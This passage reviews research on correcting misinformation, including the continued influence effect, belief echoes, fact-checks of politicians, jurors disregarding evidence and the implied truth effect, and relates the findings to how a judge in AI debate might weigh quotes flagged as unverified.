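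The experiments also provide more evidence about beliefs than about attitudes and intentions. In the study by Ecker and colleagues, correcting the vaccine myths had no significant effect on willingness to vaccinate. Nyhan points out that people sometimes accept a corrected fact and then reinterpret it to suit their politics, for example by changing whom they blame.

There is less evidence on corrections from an opponent. Most experiments deliver the correction through a news article or an impersonal label, whereas accepting a correction in a personal dispute can mean losing face. Wack and colleagues cite work by Reinero and colleagues in which fact-checks from members of the opposing political group were more likely to backfire. But *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) concludes from an online experiment that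 warnings from openly partisan fact-checkers can work.

Chang (2026), in *Unmasking the Backfire Effect*, studied replies to fact-checks on Twitter and found that blunt verdicts such as "False" drew more hostility than ambiguous ones. Chang treats toxic replies as a sign of backfire, but an angry reply doesn't show that the person's belief has become stronger. People who reply may also differ a lot from the many who read a fact-check without replying.

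The judge in an AI debate isn't the one being corrected, so losing face shouldn't matter much. A model judge could still respond badly for other reasons, since some small language models perform worse when told to correct errors.

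## Why do people keep reasoning from a claim after it has been retracted?

Corrections rarely strengthen a false belief, but they often leave part of it in place. Forgetting explains some of this. But people also keep using a false claim in their reasoning minutes after reading a retraction (a statement that the claim was wrong), even though they understood the retraction and can still report that the claim was wrong. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Similarly, a judge in an AI debate could know that a quote had failed its check and still rely on it.

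### The warehouse fire

Most research on the effect builds on a 1994 article by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert. Their participants read a story, adapted from a 1988 study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow, about a fire at a stationery warehouse.

The story consists of 13 short messages. A fire captain suspects a short circuit in the wiring of a closet. In the fifth message, a police investigator named Lucas passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Later messages describe thick, oily smoke, several explosions, and toxic fumes that put two firefighters in hospital. In the eleventh message, Lucas retracts the earlier report and says the closet was empty before the fire.

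Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave 61 students one of three versions of the story about the fire. One group read the claim about the closet and its retraction, and another read only the claim. A third read that the closet was empty, and that the man who raised the alarm managed a store across the street that sold oil paint and gas cylinders. This group therefore read about the same materials, but at a location where the materials couldn't have caused the fire.

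The students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. It had ten questions about facts in the messages, ten that required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions, and a final two about whether the students had noticed any corrections or contradictions. A coder who didn't know which version each student had read counted the answers consistent with a fire fed by carelessly stored paint and gas.

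Students who saw no retraction averaged 3.88 such answers, and those who saw one averaged 3.40. The group that read about the store averaged 1.13. If people would also average 1.13 without the claim, the retraction removed about 17% of the claim's influence, and that reduction could be due to chance.

Eighty percent of these students recalled the retraction. Even if the other 20% reasoned exactly like people who never saw one, those who recalled it would have averaged 3.28 answers, still almost three times the baseline.

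The coder scored generously, counting any reference to carelessness and any mention of the closet that didn't note it was empty. Some of these answers were legitimate, because nobody had retracted the captain's theory about the closet's wiring. But the same scoring applied to all three groups, so it can't easily explain the gap between them.

The results depended heavily on the type of question. Only 13% of the 61 students named the paint and gas when asked directly what was responsible for the fire, but about 65% mentioned them somewhere without adding that the report was wrong. The direct question failed to detect most of the influence even among students who had no reason to doubt the claim. A researcher who asked a debate judge only for the main reason behind a verdict could likewise miss the influence of a flagged quote.

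In *I know It's false*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated the original comparison online with 44 French speakers. Participants divided ten points among four answers to each of six inference questions. As in the original study, people who had read the claim and its retraction relied on the claim more than people who had never read it. The difference in the original study was large, about 1.5 standard deviations.

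Two earlier experiments, described by Laurent and colleagues, are harder to interpret. In 2019, Connor Desai and Reimers showed a control group only the retraction, which itself mentioned the paint and gas cylinders. This group referred to the paint and gas as often as people who had also read the original claim. Connor Desai and Reimers took this as continued influence in both groups. Laurent and colleagues object that the result could also mean the retraction had removed all the influence of the original claim, because people may think of paint and gas without any prompting.

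### Four explanations

People can recall a retraction and still not use it, because recalling it and explaining the events in the story call for different memories. A question about corrections reminds people of the retraction, while a question about explosions makes them think of things that explode, and the gas cylinders are the best candidate in the story. Researchers disagree about why the retraction doesn't then stop people from blaming the cylinders.

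Johnson and Seifert propose that people understand events as chains of causes, and that a retraction leaves a gap in the chain. Paint and gas explain the smoke, the explosions and the fumes, but an empty closet explains none of them. On this view, people prefer a discredited cause to no cause. If so, a claim should keep its influence only if it had a causal role. The group that read about the store supports this, since 80% of them remembered what it sold but the group rarely used the fact. A retraction should also work better if it comes with a replacement cause.

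People may instead fail to retrieve the retraction. On this account, the claim and the retraction both stay in memory, but the claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling that it was wrong takes effort. Delays should then increase reliance on the claim and reminders should reduce it, and there is evidence for both. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* found that, after a week, the corrections it tested no longer reduced reliance on the false claims. In *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026), simple reminders made the effect of a correction last significantly longer.

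People may also remember the retraction without integrating it with the claim and the conclusions they have already drawn from it. *Strategies to correct vaccine misinformation on social media for pregnant women* describes one such theory, in which correct information gradually weakens a misconception once both belong to the same network of knowledge. If a lack of integration is the problem, a retraction should work best immediately after the claim, before people have drawn conclusions from it.

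Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, tested with 64 students whether a retraction works better when it comes sooner after the claim. Some students read the retraction directly after the claim, and others read it near the end of the story. Both groups made more inferences from the claim than a control group that never saw it, and the early retraction worked no better than the late one. So people must have drawn at least some of their conclusions from the claim after reading that it was false. This counts against the simplest version of the integration account, though students could still have failed to connect the retraction to the claim even when they read one right after the other.

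Finally, people may have reasonable doubts about the retraction. Lucas reported that the closet held paint and gas, then reported that it was empty, and gave no reason for the change. Meanwhile the fire behaved as though paint and gas had been there. Suppose a reader trusts the retraction enough to put the chance of paint and gas at only 5% before considering the smoke, explosions and fumes. If those are ten times as likely with paint and gas in the closet as without, Bayes' rule gives

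$$\frac{0.05 \times 10}{0.05 \times 10 + 0.95} \approx 0.34$$

Even a reader who considers the retraction quite reliable could therefore give the discredited cause a one-in-three chance and mention it when asked what might have caused the explosions. The experimenters counted that answer as continued influence, but it isn't necessarily an error. If this account is right, the effect should be weaker among people who fully believe the retraction and when the retraction comes from a more credible source.

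### Supplying another cause

Johnson and Seifert tested the gap account with another 81 students. Some learned after the retraction that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty steel drums. The table gives the average number of answers of each kind. Direct mentions are references to the paint and gas themselves, in the written summary or the questionnaire, without any sign that the report was wrong.

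| What the students read | Inferences from paint and gas | Inferences from arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, no retraction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Claim and retraction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Claim, retraction and arson evidence | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Arson evidence, no claim | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The retraction alone again made almost no difference. Students who also got the arson evidence made about as few inferences from the paint and gas as students who had never heard of them. Better memory for the retraction can't explain this, because only 75% of the students who got the arson evidence recalled the retraction, compared with 95% of those who got the retraction alone.

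The result fits the gap account, but it also fits reasonable doubt about the retraction. Petrol can explain the flames and explosions, so once there is evidence of arson, the fire's behaviour is no longer much reason to believe there was paint. A careful reader would change their mind at the same point as a reader who only wanted a complete story.

The direct mentions are harder for the gap account to explain. Students who had a good replacement cause still mentioned the paint and gas 3.25 times on average, barely less than the other groups that had read the claim. The retrieval account would predict this, since the old claim stays in memory and keeps coming to mind.

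The replacement also seems to work only if it comes from the story itself. In a later experiment, people who had to invent their own alternative causes after the retraction relied on the claim just as much. An unverified tag resembles a bare retraction because it discredits a quote without replacing it. In a debate, the opponent can offer another account of the same events, but nobody does this in consultancy.

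### Warning people about the effect

In 2010, three psychologists at the University of Western Australia tested whether people could resist the effect if they knew about it. They gave 125 students a story about a minibus accident, told in a series of messages. The fourth message described the passengers as elderly people returning to a nursing home, and for most groups the eleventh message retracted this. The psychologists then asked questions such as why it had been difficult to get the passengers out, which students could answer by mentioning frailty.

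Students who never saw a retraction referred to the passengers' age an average of 5.06 times out of 20. Those who saw only a retraction averaged 4.04, a difference that could be due to chance. A general warning before the story that news reports sometimes contain unchecked facts reduced the average to 3.36. A specific warning that explained the continued influence effect and gave two examples reduced it to 2.12. Replacing the retracted detail with another (the passengers were college hockey players coming home from a victory party) worked about as well, with an average of 2.22.

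Students who received the specific warning wrote about as much as those who saw only the retraction, and remembered the other facts about as well, so the warning didn't work by making people say less. This result is more encouraging than the one for general warnings on news feeds, which also reduced belief in true headlines. But the experiment measured memory for true facts, not belief in them, so it can't show that discernment improved.

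Another experiment gave people both the specific warning and the information about the hockey players. References to age fell to 1.04, but 17 of the 42 people still made at least one. Nobody did in a comparison group that read about young hockey players from the start, so these references came from the retracted claim rather than from ordinary guesses about bus accidents.

The gap account alone can't explain these results, because the specific warning left the gap open and still worked as well as filling it. The researchers favour the explanation that a warning makes people check where a thought came from before they use it. Alternatively, students may infer from a detailed explanation of the effect which answers the experimenters regard as mistakes.

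The same experiment provides a small test of whether people keep using a claim because they reasonably doubt its retraction. The researchers asked 17 people in the combined group whether they had believed the retraction. The 7 who doubted it or weren't sure made an average of 1.29 references to age, and the 10 who believed it made 1.30. Doubt therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, although a real difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

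On balance, retrieval failure has the best support as an explanation of why a claim still influences people after a warning or a replacement cause. The gap account and reasonable doubt both help explain why a retraction alone has so little effect. Several of these processes could operate in the same person, so the experiments don't require a choice between them.

### How much influence survives?

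Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, give widely different estimates of the size of the effect. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found r = -0.05 (p = .045). The correlation r can range from -1 to 1. Zero would mean that corrections had entirely removed the effect of the misinformation, so a little of it remained on average.

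Other meta-analyses use d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a d of about 0.10. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of that size means that the average person who read a false claim and its correction would believe the claim more strongly than about 54% of people who never read it.

*Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Chan, Jones and colleagues, found far larger effects across 52 samples with 6,878 participants. Presenting misinformation had effects of d = 2.41 to 3.08, and correcting it had effects of 1.14 to 1.33. The influence that persisted after correction was 0.75 to 1.06. At 0.75, the average person who received a correction would still believe the claim more strongly than about 77% of people who never read it.

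The influence that survives correction is therefore seven to ten times as large in *Debunking* as in Walter and Tukachinsky's analysis. The two teams included different experiments, which could explain much of this gap. Both averages are also compatible with the warehouse experiments, because an average over many designs can be small even if the effect is large when a correction removes the central cause of an event and offers no other cause in its place.

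The conditions that strengthen or weaken corrections are probably more useful than the averages. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they are coherent, fit the audience's worldview and come from the source of the original claim. They work less well when that source was credible, when people had read the claim several times, or when time had passed before the correction. Walter and Tukachinsky think this pattern supports accounts based on mental models, such as the gap account. But a reader with reasonable doubts would also give more weight to a claim from a credible source, and to a retraction from the person who made the claim.

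In *Debunking*, misinformation persisted more strongly when people had thought of reasons to support it. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that corrections work best when they explain in detail why a claim is wrong. This puts correction flags at a disadvantage in a debate, because a debater can give many reasons for a claim but the flag gives only a verdict.

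### The dispute over science misinformation

The most pessimistic meta-analysis covers false claims about science, such as that COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips. Chan and Albarracín (2023), in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, concluded that attempts to debunk such claims "were, on average, not successful". They estimated an average effect of d = 0.19 (95% confidence interval -0.06 to 0.43) from 205 effect sizes in 74 reports.

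That figure is out of date. Chan and Albarracín later found mistakes in how they had coded the effect sizes and submitted a correction. Their corrected estimate is d = 0.11, with an interval from -0.04 to 0.26. The corrected dataset contains 245 effect sizes from 75 studies. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, so the correction didn't change their conclusion.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, argue that the null result comes from pooling two different effects: how far belief falls after a correction, and how far it remains above the level of people who never saw the misinformation. Chan and Albarracín counted the fall as positive and the remainder as negative, and called the combination the debunking effect.

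A simplified case shows why this combination is easy to misread. Suppose misinformation raises belief by $m$ and a correction then lowers it by $c$, leaving a remainder of $m - c$. The average of the fall and the reversed remainder is

$$\frac{c - (m - c)}{2} = c - \frac{m}{2}$$

The combined score is zero when the correction removes exactly half of the misinformation's effect, which most people would call a partial success. For example, if a false claim raises belief from 30 to 70 out of 100 and a correction lowers it to 50, the correction has removed 20 points of the effect and left 20, so the score is zero.

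In *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Simmons (2025) analysed the two effects separately in the corrected data. Corrections significantly reduced belief (d = 0.48), but the misinformation's remaining influence was also statistically significant (d = 0.39). Chan and Albarracín used a different statistical model and got 0.39 for the reduction and 0.34 for the remaining influence. Their figures suggest that corrections remove slightly more than half of the influence, but this is only a rough estimate because most of the experiments measured just one of the two effects.

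Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend the combined measure in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. They had planned to study what makes corrections more or less successful, not the average effect, and combining the measures let them use more experiments, since only 28% provided both. They also define debunking as eliminating a misconception, not just weakening it. They told Simmons that they had used established multivariate methods rather than simply averaging the effects. Simmons points out that the simple average is also 0.11.

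The measure may still suit their original purpose, but they go too far in writing that a negative debunking effect would signal backfire. In the simplified case, it would only mean that the correction removed less than half of the claim's influence. If belief rose from 30 to 70 and a correction lowered it to 60, the score would be -10, even though the correction had moved belief in the right direction.

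Some readers have misunderstood the result, though the two sides disagree about how many. Butler and colleagues judged that 35% of 52 papers citing the meta-analysis used it to claim that corrections have little or no effect on science misinformation. Chan and Albarracín counted only six papers, or 12%. They excluded some papers because they considered these to be about the debunking effect, not the correction effect. One excluded paper called debunking "not only ineffective on average" but often counterproductive, which few readers would take to mean that corrections remove about half of the misinformation's influence.

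Chan and Albarracín's best argument is that publication bias seems to run in opposite directions in two sets of experiments. Published experiments on how far a correction lowers belief seem to be missing weak effects, while those on how much influence the claim keeps seem to be missing cases where it kept little. Combining the two sets makes the distribution of results more symmetrical, but opposite biases don't necessarily cancel, and the pattern suggests that the average for each set is too high. *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, a reanalysis by Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), found that the debunking effect is more robust under some statistical methods than others.

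The two sides agree that corrections reduce belief in false claims about science but don't eliminate it. Simmons advises against citing even his separate averages, because the underlying experiments differ too much for an average to be meaningful.

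## When a belief is corrected, does the verdict follow?

The judge in an AI debate picks an answer rather than ruling on each quote, so a flag that lowers belief in one quote matters only if it also changes how the judge weighs the whole case. The continued influence effect is a reason to doubt that it will, since people keep using a claim in their reasoning after they accept that it was false. Political scientists have studied whether correcting a claim changes people's overall opinion of a candidate, and legal researchers have studied whether jurors and judges can disregard a statement they have heard when they reach a verdict.

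### Belief echoes

A false accusation can damage someone's reputation even among people who know it is false. Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, found this in three experiments on political information and called the lasting damage a belief echo. Thorson and Stohler (2018), in *Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace*, describe one of the experiments. One group read a news article that contained a false claim about a candidate and then a correction. Another group read the article without the correction, and a third saw neither the claim nor the correction. The correction completely removed belief in the claim, but people who read both still rated the candidate lower than people who saw neither. Echoes appeared even when the correction came immediately.

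Thorson's doctoral dissertation (2013), also titled *Belief Echoes*, proposes two ways this could happen. An accusation may provoke a stronger feeling than its correction, so the reader's running impression of the candidate falls further than it recovers. Or the reader may reason that a candidate who attracts false accusations has probably done something else wrong.

That reasoning can be reasonable, because accusers may pick targets who already look guilty. But it makes little sense in a debate, where the rules require someone to argue for each answer. A debater with a weak case needs invented evidence more than one with a strong case, so a fake quote is, if anything, a sign that the debater had no better quote.

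Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, tested whether a refuted accusation still affects how people rate a candidate. In two experiments, with 437 and 517 Americans, participants read short biographies of fictional candidates and then two mock social media posts about each. Some candidates were accused of misconduct and then cleared by a factual refutation, some were only accused, and some were neither accused nor cleared. Participants rated the cleared candidates lower than those never accused, by 0.56 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second. After 20 to 30 minutes, the gap was 0.27 in both. The standard deviation here is a measure of how much the gap varied between people. If the gap followed a bell curve, about 71% of people in the first experiment rated the cleared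 candidates lower at first, and about 61% did so after the delay.

Participants also chose which of two candidates they would vote for, a measure closer to a verdict. They chose candidates who had been cleared of an accusation less often than candidates who had never been accused, with effects of 0.26 and 0.23 standard deviations after the short delay and 0.22 after two days.

Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the gap in ratings. The gap remained when Cohen and colleagues looked only at candidates whose posts the participant later recognised correctly, including the refutation. This counts against the simplest version of the retrieval account, although recognising a refutation on a test is easier than thinking of it unprompted while rating a candidate.

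### Retracted allegations about ordinary people

Experiments about people who aren't politicians give weaker results. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, each with about 300 Americans. Participants read 27 statements about a man named John, supposedly from his acquaintances. Most were dull, such as that he sings in the car, but some participants also read that he had done something bad. For half of those people, a later statement retracted the allegation. Everyone then rated John's likability from 1 to 7. The table compares each group with people who never read the allegation.

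| Allegation | Drop in likability without a retraction | Drop remaining after a retraction |
|---|---|---|
| John had an affair with his best friend's wife | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| John kicked his dog hard in the head | 1.51 | 0.31 |
| John cut down his neighbours' chestnut tree | 0.69 | None (a rise of 0.08) |

After the retraction, the remaining drop in John's reputation was statistically significant only for the allegation that he kicked a dog, so Mickelberg and colleagues describe their evidence as mixed. But the retraction removed about four-fifths of the damage from both the dog-kicking and affair allegations. The results may differ mainly because the dog-kicking allegation did twice as much harm, which made the last fifth easier to detect. Further tests couldn't show that the remaining effects of the other two allegations were negligible. Combining the three experiments gave a standardised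 effect of -0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.35 to 0.09.

Earlier studies disagree too. In one, people were told that a student had slapped his girlfriend, but once the claim was retracted they no longer thought any less of him. Four more experiments by Mickelberg and others also found no lasting effect. But in another study, a retracted diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression still lowered people's opinion of a patient.

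Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that an allegation may last longer when it fits what people already believe, such as a stereotype about mental illness. They report that Thorson's false story, about donations from a convicted felon, hurt a candidate only when the participant opposed the candidate's party. But Thorson's dissertation reports that the emotional kind of echo appears across party lines, while the reasoned kind appears mostly when the claim fits the reader's politics. Party can't be the whole explanation, because the posts in the study by Cohen and colleagues contained few party cues and the effect didn't depend on participants' politics.

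On balance, a clear retraction seems to undo most of the damage to an overall impression, but often not all of it. Even a small remaining effect could change the verdict in a close case.

### Inferences left standing

Someone who reads that a manager committed fraud may conclude that the manager is greedy and can't be trusted with money. A correction of the fraud claim doesn't mention greed or trust, so the reader may stop believing the accusation but still hold those conclusions.

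Dian van Huijstee's dissertation at VU Amsterdam, *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don’t Always Matter* (2026), identifies such inferences as a key reason why corrected claims continue to shape attitudes. The main evidence is in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail* (van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, 263 American adults read a news article about a fictional fraud, and half then read a correction. In another, 429 Dutch adults saw corrections in several formats. In both, corrections weakened belief in the false claim more than they weakened beliefs about the accused person's character and likely behaviour.

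The explanation is plausible, but comparing the two reductions doesn't establish it. Suppose an article raises belief in the fraud from 10 to 80 out of 100, and belief that the manager is dishonest from 40 to 60. A perfect correction would return both beliefs to their starting levels, lowering the first by 70 points and the second by only 20. All the participants in the American experiment read the accusation, so comparing corrected and uncorrected readers can't show whether the inference outlasted the correction or was weak to begin with.

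Other chapters of the dissertation compare people's beliefs with their feelings. Corrections, particularly those that explained the error, lowered the perceived truth of a claim more than they improved negative attitudes. But after a correction of positive claims related to COVID-19, people's evaluations were lower than before they had read the claims. Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler found a similar "punishment effect" in three experiments on politicians who lost credit for something good.

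A correction can therefore move an overall judgment too far as well as too little. Punishing the politician could make sense if the reader suspects them of spreading the false praise, but not if a stranger made it up.

### Fact-checks of Donald Trump

In the experiments so far, the corrected claims were about a person. A debater's fake quote is more like a false claim made by a politician, because the correction is also evidence about the speaker.

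Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, tested corrections of this kind during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Their first study, the crime study mentioned earlier, had samples of 1,203 and 2,983 people. A control group read about birdwatching. Everyone else read a news article about Trump's convention speech, in which he described rising crime. For some, the article added FBI figures showing a long-term fall. Others read the figures and a statement by Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, rejecting them. A final group also read his argument that the FBI couldn't be trusted.

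In the smaller sample, Trump supporters who read the uncorrected article rated the change in crime at 4.17 on a scale where 5 meant the largest increase. The fact-check lowered this to 3.31. The rating was 3.62 when readers also saw Manafort's rejection of the fact-check, and 3.65 when they saw his attack on the FBI as well. So the correction still lowered ratings when someone on the readers' own side attacked it directly, though probably by less.

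Trump supporters' opinion of Trump fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale in the smaller sample and by 0.21 in the larger one. Neither drop was statistically significant. Weighting the two by their precision gives a fall of about 0.16, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.03. That is small compared with the fall of almost a full point in the belief about crime, but it doesn't prove there was no effect.

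The correction may have changed so little because Trump's claim had won him almost no support to begin with. Compared with the control article on birdwatching, the uncorrected claim raised his supporters' opinion of him by only about 0.10 and 0.05 points, which could easily be chance. The correction could still have hurt him by making him look dishonest, but his supporters may have already allowed for his exaggerations. They also trusted the article and the federal crime statistics less when the article included the fact-check.

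A second study recruited 1,546 people before the first presidential debate and surveyed them again as soon as it ended. Half saw a correction of Trump's claim that jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Among 825 supporters of either candidate, the correction weakened the mistaken belief that unemployment had risen. Belief fell by 0.54 points on a five-point scale for Trump supporters and 0.34 for Clinton supporters. Five days later, Trump supporters who had seen the correction were a little less likely to think he had won the debate. Their opinion of him and their voting intentions had not measurably changed.

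Both studies corrected only one claim, but a series of corrections gives people a better reason to revise their opinion of the speaker. In *Does truth matter to voters?*, Aird, Ecker and colleagues (2018) showed 370 Australians real statements by one of two party leaders, Bill Shorten or Malcolm Turnbull, and then fact-checked them. Support for the politician didn't change among participants who saw four false statements and four true ones, but it fell among those who saw four false statements and one true one, even when he led the party they preferred. This second group's feelings towards him dropped from 0.48 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

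The balanced condition explains an earlier null result. In *Processing political misinformation*, Swire and colleagues (2017) fact-checked four true and four false statements by Trump. The fact-checks changed people's beliefs about the statements but not their feelings toward him or their voting intentions. The size of the effect may also depend on the country. Aird and colleagues report that when Americans saw mostly false statements by Trump or Bernie Sanders, their feelings toward the politician fell only from 0.45 to 0.43.

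Coppock and colleagues (2023) confirmed the effect on beliefs with 21 fact-checks during the 2020 US election, which reduced false beliefs by an average of 10.5 points out of 100. In a preprint of the same study, they call the effects that earlier researchers found on attitudes towards the politician "minuscule at best". However, *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) cites recent experiments in which facts changed policy attitudes and even candidate preferences. So facts can change a verdict, even though the effects in the Trump studies were small. Those studies tested brief corrections of a few claims about one of the best-known people in the world, whereas a debate judge usually starts with no loyalty to either answer and has only a few pieces of evidence.

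### When a court tells people to disregard something

Courts have a procedure that resembles flagging. When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge tells them to disregard it, and they must base their verdict on the remaining evidence.

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it didn't eliminate the effect.

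Jurors may have a good reason to disobey an instruction to disregard evidence, because courts exclude some evidence that is probably true. Kassin and Sommers (1997), in *Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury*, gave mock jurors the transcript of a murder trial in which a wiretap recording incriminated the defendant. Jurors disregarded the recording as instructed when they were told that the judge had excluded it because it was hard to make out. When they were told that the police had obtained it illegally, it still influenced their verdicts. An illegal recording of a confession is still strong evidence of guilt, so these jurors broke the court's rule but did not necessarily reason badly about what had happened.

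Professional judges have the same difficulty. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) gave sitting judges hypothetical cases, some of which included information they were legally required to ignore. The judges' decisions shifted after they learned of a demand made in settlement talks, a conversation protected by lawyer-client privilege, or a plaintiff's criminal record, even when they had ruled the information inadmissible themselves.

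But the judges did ignore a confession that police had obtained in violation of the right to a lawyer. When deciding whether police had good enough grounds for a search, they also ignored what the search had turned up. Both kinds of information were highly relevant, so the reason for exclusion can't be the only thing that matters. Judges may find it easier to follow rules that they apply often.

The result about the unclear recording is the most relevant to AI debate, because an unverified tag also casts doubt on whether the evidence is reliable. The average in the meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues probably understates how well people can discount evidence because it may be unreliable. But the comparison is weaker if the checker is strict, because a judge who is told to trust only verified quotes may treat the tag as a technicality if they suspect that a quote failed over one miscopied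 word.

### Did the judge fail to discount the claim?

An unchanged verdict is reasonable when the other evidence is enough to support it. Suppose everything except one quote favours the factory over the prison by odds of 9 to 1, and the quote triples those odds to 27 to 1. If the quote turns out to be fake, a judge who discounts it completely will lower the probability of the factory from 0.96 to 0.90 and still choose the factory.

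Now suppose the rest of the evidence slightly favours the prison, with odds of 2 to 3 for the factory. The same quote raises those odds to 2 to 1, which moves the factory's probability from 0.40 to 0.67. Discounting the quote should switch the verdict back to the prison, so a judge who stays with the factory has probably failed to discount it.

To tell these cases apart, an experiment needs judges who never see the quote. Research on juries uses this comparison: as *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* explains, jurors who hear inadmissible evidence convict more often than jurors who don't, even when the admissible evidence is the same. Let $v_0$ be the average probability that judges give to the factory when the quote is absent, $v_1$ when it appears without a flag, and $v_f$ when it appears with one. The share of the quote's influence that survives the flag is

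$$\frac{v_f - v_0}{v_1 - v_0}$$

If $v_0$ is 0.40 and $v_1$ is 0.67, a $v_f$ of 0.67 means the flag had no effect on the verdict, and 0.40 means it removed all of the quote's influence. If $v_0$ and $v_1$ are almost equal, the quote barely affected the verdict, so the experiment can't test whether judges discount it. Trump's claim about crime came close to this case because it had little effect on opinions of Trump.

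A share above zero isn't always a mistake, because checkers sometimes flag true claims. Suppose a judge would give the factory a probability of 0.67 if they knew the quote was real and 0.40 if they knew it was fake. A claim flagged by the better checker in the earlier example still has a 0.14 chance of being true, so the judge should end at about 0.44. A claim flagged by the weaker checker has a 0.39 chance of being true, so the judge should end at about 0.50. An experimenter who expected 0.40 in both cases would wrongly fault the judge in the second case for keeping more than a third of the quote's influence.

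The flag may also justify a verdict below $v_0$ if it suggests that the debater invents evidence and so deserves less trust on other claims. An experimenter can separate this effect from simple discounting by telling some judges that someone else, such as a careless typist, made the error.

These comparisons need probabilities, or many yes-or-no verdicts on close cases. In the example with odds of 9 to 1, a judge who discounted the quote completely and one who ignored the flag would make the same choice, so an experiment that recorded only choices could not distinguish them.

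## What do readers conclude about claims that carry no flag?

A verdict also depends on claims that nobody flagged, and these usually far outnumber the flagged ones. Fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of what people post, because inventing a story takes much less work than disproving it. A post without a flag may have passed a check, or nobody may have checked it. If readers tend to assume that it passed, warnings on some false claims will raise belief in the unflagged ones. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) named this effect and tested it in two experiments.

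### Why a missing flag is evidence

Pennycook and colleagues began with a model of a reader who uses Bayes' rule. The reader has some initial belief in a headline, and opinions about how likely fact-checkers are to have examined it and how often they make mistakes.

In a simple version of the model, let $c$ be the chance that the checker examines a claim and $e$ the chance that it then gets the answer wrong. The checker puts a warning only on claims it judges false. A true claim gets a warning if the checker examines it and makes a mistake, which has probability $ce$. A false claim gets one if the checker examines it and is right, which has probability $c(1-e)$. So a true claim has no warning with probability $1-ce$, and a false claim has none with probability $1-c(1-e)$. If the reader's initial belief is $\pi$, then

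$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{no warning}) = \frac{\pi(1-ce)}{\pi(1-ce) + (1-\pi)(1-c(1-e))}$$

Suppose a reader gives each claim a 0.5 probability of being true, and a checker examines half of all claims and misjudges 10% of those. Then 95% of true claims and 55% of false claims carry no flag, so the reader's belief in an unflagged claim should rise to 0.95/1.50, or about 0.63.

Belief in an untagged claim rises if the checker examines some claims and is right more often than wrong, but how much it rises depends heavily on the share of claims the checker examines. Belief should rise to 0.83 if the checker examines 90% of claims, but only to 0.51 if it examines 5%.

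The implied truth effect is therefore not a bias in itself. In the example with 50% coverage, the reader should expect 25 of every 100 claims to be flagged and should give each of those a 0.10 probability of being true. The probability for the other 75 rises to 0.63, and the average over all 100 is still 0.5. A reader who believes flagged claims less without believing unflagged ones more has become more suspicious overall for no reason.

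The effect disappears in the model if the checker also tags the claims it judges true. An untagged claim is then one that the checker never examined, which is equally likely for true and false claims, so belief stays at 0.5. This depends on the checker choosing claims without regard to their truth. If it examines 60% of false claims and 20% of true ones because it looks for suspicious material, belief in an untagged claim should still rise to 0.67. (The calculation changes again if a debater chooses what gets checked.)

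### Accuracy and sharing

The first experiment tested whether people rate untagged headlines as more accurate when other headlines are tagged. In the summer of 2017, 5,271 Americans rated 24 political headlines, half of them false. The control group saw no tags. The other group saw six of the 12 false headlines with the tag Facebook used at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers".

On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered ratings by 0.032 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.052). Untagged headlines in the same group were rated 0.011 higher than in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.018). The increase was about the same for false headlines, which rose from 0.220 to 0.229, and true ones, which rose from 0.530 to 0.542. It also didn't depend measurably on whether the headline suited the reader's politics.

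Pennycook and colleagues asked some people in the warning group what they had concluded about untagged headlines. Of these, 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified them, 28.3% gave another answer, and the rest thought that nobody had checked them yet. Both effects were small, perhaps because many people overlooked the tag or didn't understand it.

People were right to give untagged headlines more credit. Half of all the headlines were true, but 12 of the 18 untagged ones were true. A reader who knew how the experimenters had assigned the tags would have raised their estimate of the chance that an untagged headline was true from 50% to 67%, much more than participants did.

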